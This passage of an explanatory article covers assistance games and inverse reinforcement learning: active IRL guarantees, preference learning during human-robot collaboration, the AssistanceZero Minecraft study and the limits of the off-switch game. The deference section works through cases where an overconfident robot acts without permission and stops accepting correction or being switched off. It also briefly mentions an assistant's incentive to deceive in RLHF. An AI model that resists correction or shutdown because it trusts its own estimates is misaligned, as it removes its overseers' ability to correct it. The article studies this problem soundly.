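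*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) uses this distinction to choose which demonstrations to request. Its method, PAC-EIG, takes the range of plausible rewards that Bayesian IRL produces. For each possible starting point, it estimates how much a demonstration would reveal about where the robot's current policy makes serious mistakes. It then requests the demonstration expected to reveal the most.

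The aim is a policy that is *probably approximately correct*: with probability at least $1-\delta$, it loses no more than $\varepsilon$ compared with the best policy. The proof has three steps:

1. If no policy meets this standard yet, there is at least one situation where the robot has a significant chance of making a costly mistake.
2. The person would behave noticeably differently there depending on whether the robot's choice is right, so watching them yields at least a certain minimum amount of information.
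3. The robot's initial uncertainty is finite, so it can't keep gaining that amount forever.

Bajgar and colleagues say that this is the first such guarantee for active IRL with demonstrators who make mistakes. With $|S|$ situations and $|A|$ actions, the expected number of requests is at most

$$\frac{4\,h\,|A|^2(|A|-1)^3\,|S|}{\delta\,\big(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\big)^2}$$

where $h$ measures the initial uncertainty and is at most $\ln(3)\,|S||A|(|A|-1)$. The bound is extremely loose. For 100 situations, four actions, $\beta = 4$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, it allows about 1.5 trillion requests. In experiments on a grid of 100 squares, a version of the method that gives more weight to frequently visited squares met the same standard of $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$ after about 50, each for a single action.

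Choosing requests badly can prevent learning altogether. An earlier method requested demonstrations where the person's actions were hardest to predict. One test grid had a "jail" that the agent couldn't leave. Every action there was equally useless, so the simulated expert acted at random. The earlier method requested demonstrations from the jail every time and learned nothing useful, while both of Bajgar and colleagues' methods found the best policy within 10 requests. On another grid, a different older method that looks for the largest possible losses did about as well as theirs. The theory assumes that the robot knows $\beta$ and how actions change the situation, and the experiments used only simulated experts.

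### Learning from what people do while they give feedback

Someone working alongside a robot has little time for questions, but their work also provides evidence of their preferences. *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a person assembling a pizza while a robot passes the ingredients. The person can give *explicit* feedback by pressing buttons to approve or disapprove of what the robot does, and their choice of what to do next serves as *implicit* feedback.

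The method, PIE, assumes that one set of preference weights describes both how the person wants to work and how they want the robot to work. It treats each of the person's actions as a Boltzmann choice among the available actions. Approving a robot's action counts as choosing it over the alternatives, and disapproving counts as choosing one of the alternatives.

Suppose the robot considers it equally likely that the person wants the cheese early or late. If the person's next step is three times as likely, and their button press four times as likely, when they want it late, the combined odds are 12 to 1 in favor of "late", a probability of about 92%. The button press alone would give 80%. The combined estimate would mislead the robot if the person's own habits differed from what they want in a helper.

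In simulations, combining the two kinds of feedback gave better estimates of people's preferences than using one kind. Candon and colleagues report a similar trend with real users in the laboratory.

### Building houses with an uncertain helper

Solving assistance games exactly takes a lot of computation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in their cooperative IRL paper that one planner can compute the best pair of policies by treating the goal as a hidden part of the situation. This is exponentially easier than solving a general game in which two players have private information, but the computation still has to cover every combination of situation and goal, and how each action might change the robot's beliefs. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced a faster exact method that could handle larger games, such as cooking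 with three ingredients and various recipes, but these games were still far from realistic problems.

The largest experiment since then appears to be in *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), where an assistant helps a person build a house in a version of the video game *Minecraft*. Only the person can see the blueprint. With 1,100 grid positions and ten types of block, there are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies. Both players gain a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose a point for each incorrect one.

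The researchers first tried PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm often used in RLHF. It learned to do almost nothing, because an assistant that doesn't know the goal at first misplaces most of its blocks and loses points. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. One part of its network predicts which block belongs in each position, another predicts what the person will do next, and a search algorithm uses both predictions to plan. With the same simulated builder, the best version of PPO built 7% of the house and AssistanceZero built 27%.

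Training also needed a realistic simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions. Simulated builders trained only to maximise reward built much faster than people and predicted people's actions poorly. Builders trained by behaviour cloning predicted those actions well but were too slow, apparently because their errors compounded. Combining cloning with planning came closest to people's behaviour overall.

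They then compared their assistant with two others. One was pretrained to predict a builder's actions, much as a code-completion tool predicts a programmer's next line. The other was also fine-tuned to imitate an expert human assistant. These are the results with the best simulated builder:

| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
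| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned on an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In one study, 16 people each built the same house alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human assistant, in random order after a practice round. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the fine-tuned assistant's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, when it built a wall too high and the person removed a block or two, it removed other misplaced blocks itself.

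This is good evidence that a system can be useful while uncertain among a vast number of goals, but weaker evidence that assistance games beat current methods for training chatbots. The researchers ran no full RLHF baseline because they thought people would struggle to judge single steps such as moving left. The fine-tuned assistant had only about nine sessions of expert help to imitate. During training, a program that knew the blueprint scored every block, but nobody has a comparably exact specification of what a chatbot's users want.

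Laidlaw and colleagues suggest replacing the blueprint with written descriptions of tasks. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The researchers expect the assistant to have less incentive to deceive than in RLHF, since fooling the simulated user wouldn't fool the judge. For programming, the judge could be a set of hidden tests, which would reward an assistant for finding bugs the user hadn't noticed. The approach would still depend on the judge being hard to fool and on the simulated users resembling real ones.

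### When deference fails

In the off-switch game, the benefit of deferring depends on the robot having accurate beliefs. Suppose an action gains 10 points if it is good and loses 10 if it is bad. The probability that it is good is 0.6, but the robot believes it is 0.99. The person errs 5% of the time, and the robot thinks its own chance of error is only 1%, so it acts without permission. It earns 2 points on average, when deferring would have earned 5.5. Uncertainty protects people only if the robot is uncertain about the right things. If it assigns zero probability to the person's true goal, no amount of correction will teach it that goal.

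In the interview, Hadfield-Menell describes *Should Robots be Obedient?*, his paper with Smitha Milli on this problem. A robot that assumes people care about only a few things becomes overconfident and disobeys more often than it should. He says designers can rarely list everything that matters, so a robot that knows only part of what people want should put more weight on obedience than on its own estimates. This advice is sensible, but someone has to build it in, because the robot's own calculation would lead it to do the opposite.

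A robot can also misjudge how rational people are. If it overestimates their rationality, it can read too much into their mistakes and behave badly, while a robot that underestimates it learns less from them. Hadfield-Menell suggests erring slightly towards underestimating.

The robot also has less reason to defer as it learns. Suppose it starts at $p = 0.6$ and asks a person who errs 5% of the time, and the person approves the action. Approval is 19 times as likely if the action is good, so the odds rise from 1.5 to 28.5, and $p$ becomes 0.966. The robot's chance of being wrong is now 3.4%, lower than the person's 5%, so after a single approval it has no reason to let the person stop the same action next time.

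Defenders of the approach can answer that this is how a good assistant should behave. If the robot's model is right, a person who overrules it at that point is usually making a mistake, and obeying would lower that person's reward. But a robot with a wrong model becomes just as confident, and it stops accepting correction when correction would be most valuable. Even a robot that is certain of someone's goal still needs an off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out in their paper on the game that the person may know a fact about the world that the robot doesn't, such as that a bridge is closed.

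Finally, the basic game includes only one person. Suppose an action is worth +10 to a robot's owner and −15 to a neighbour. An owner who judges their own interests perfectly will let it go ahead, for a combined loss of 5 points. The robot's deference protects only what the owner cares about. To defer to both people, it would need a rule for combining their wishes, which brings all the difficulties of voting.

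A system's designer and its users may also be in conflict. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from what people tweeted at it, and users of the website 4chan organised to make it repeat extremist views. Hadfield-Menell considers Tay to have been too responsive to the people it dealt with. The more control a designer keeps to prevent this kind of misuse, the less an ordinary user can correct the system when it misunderstands them.
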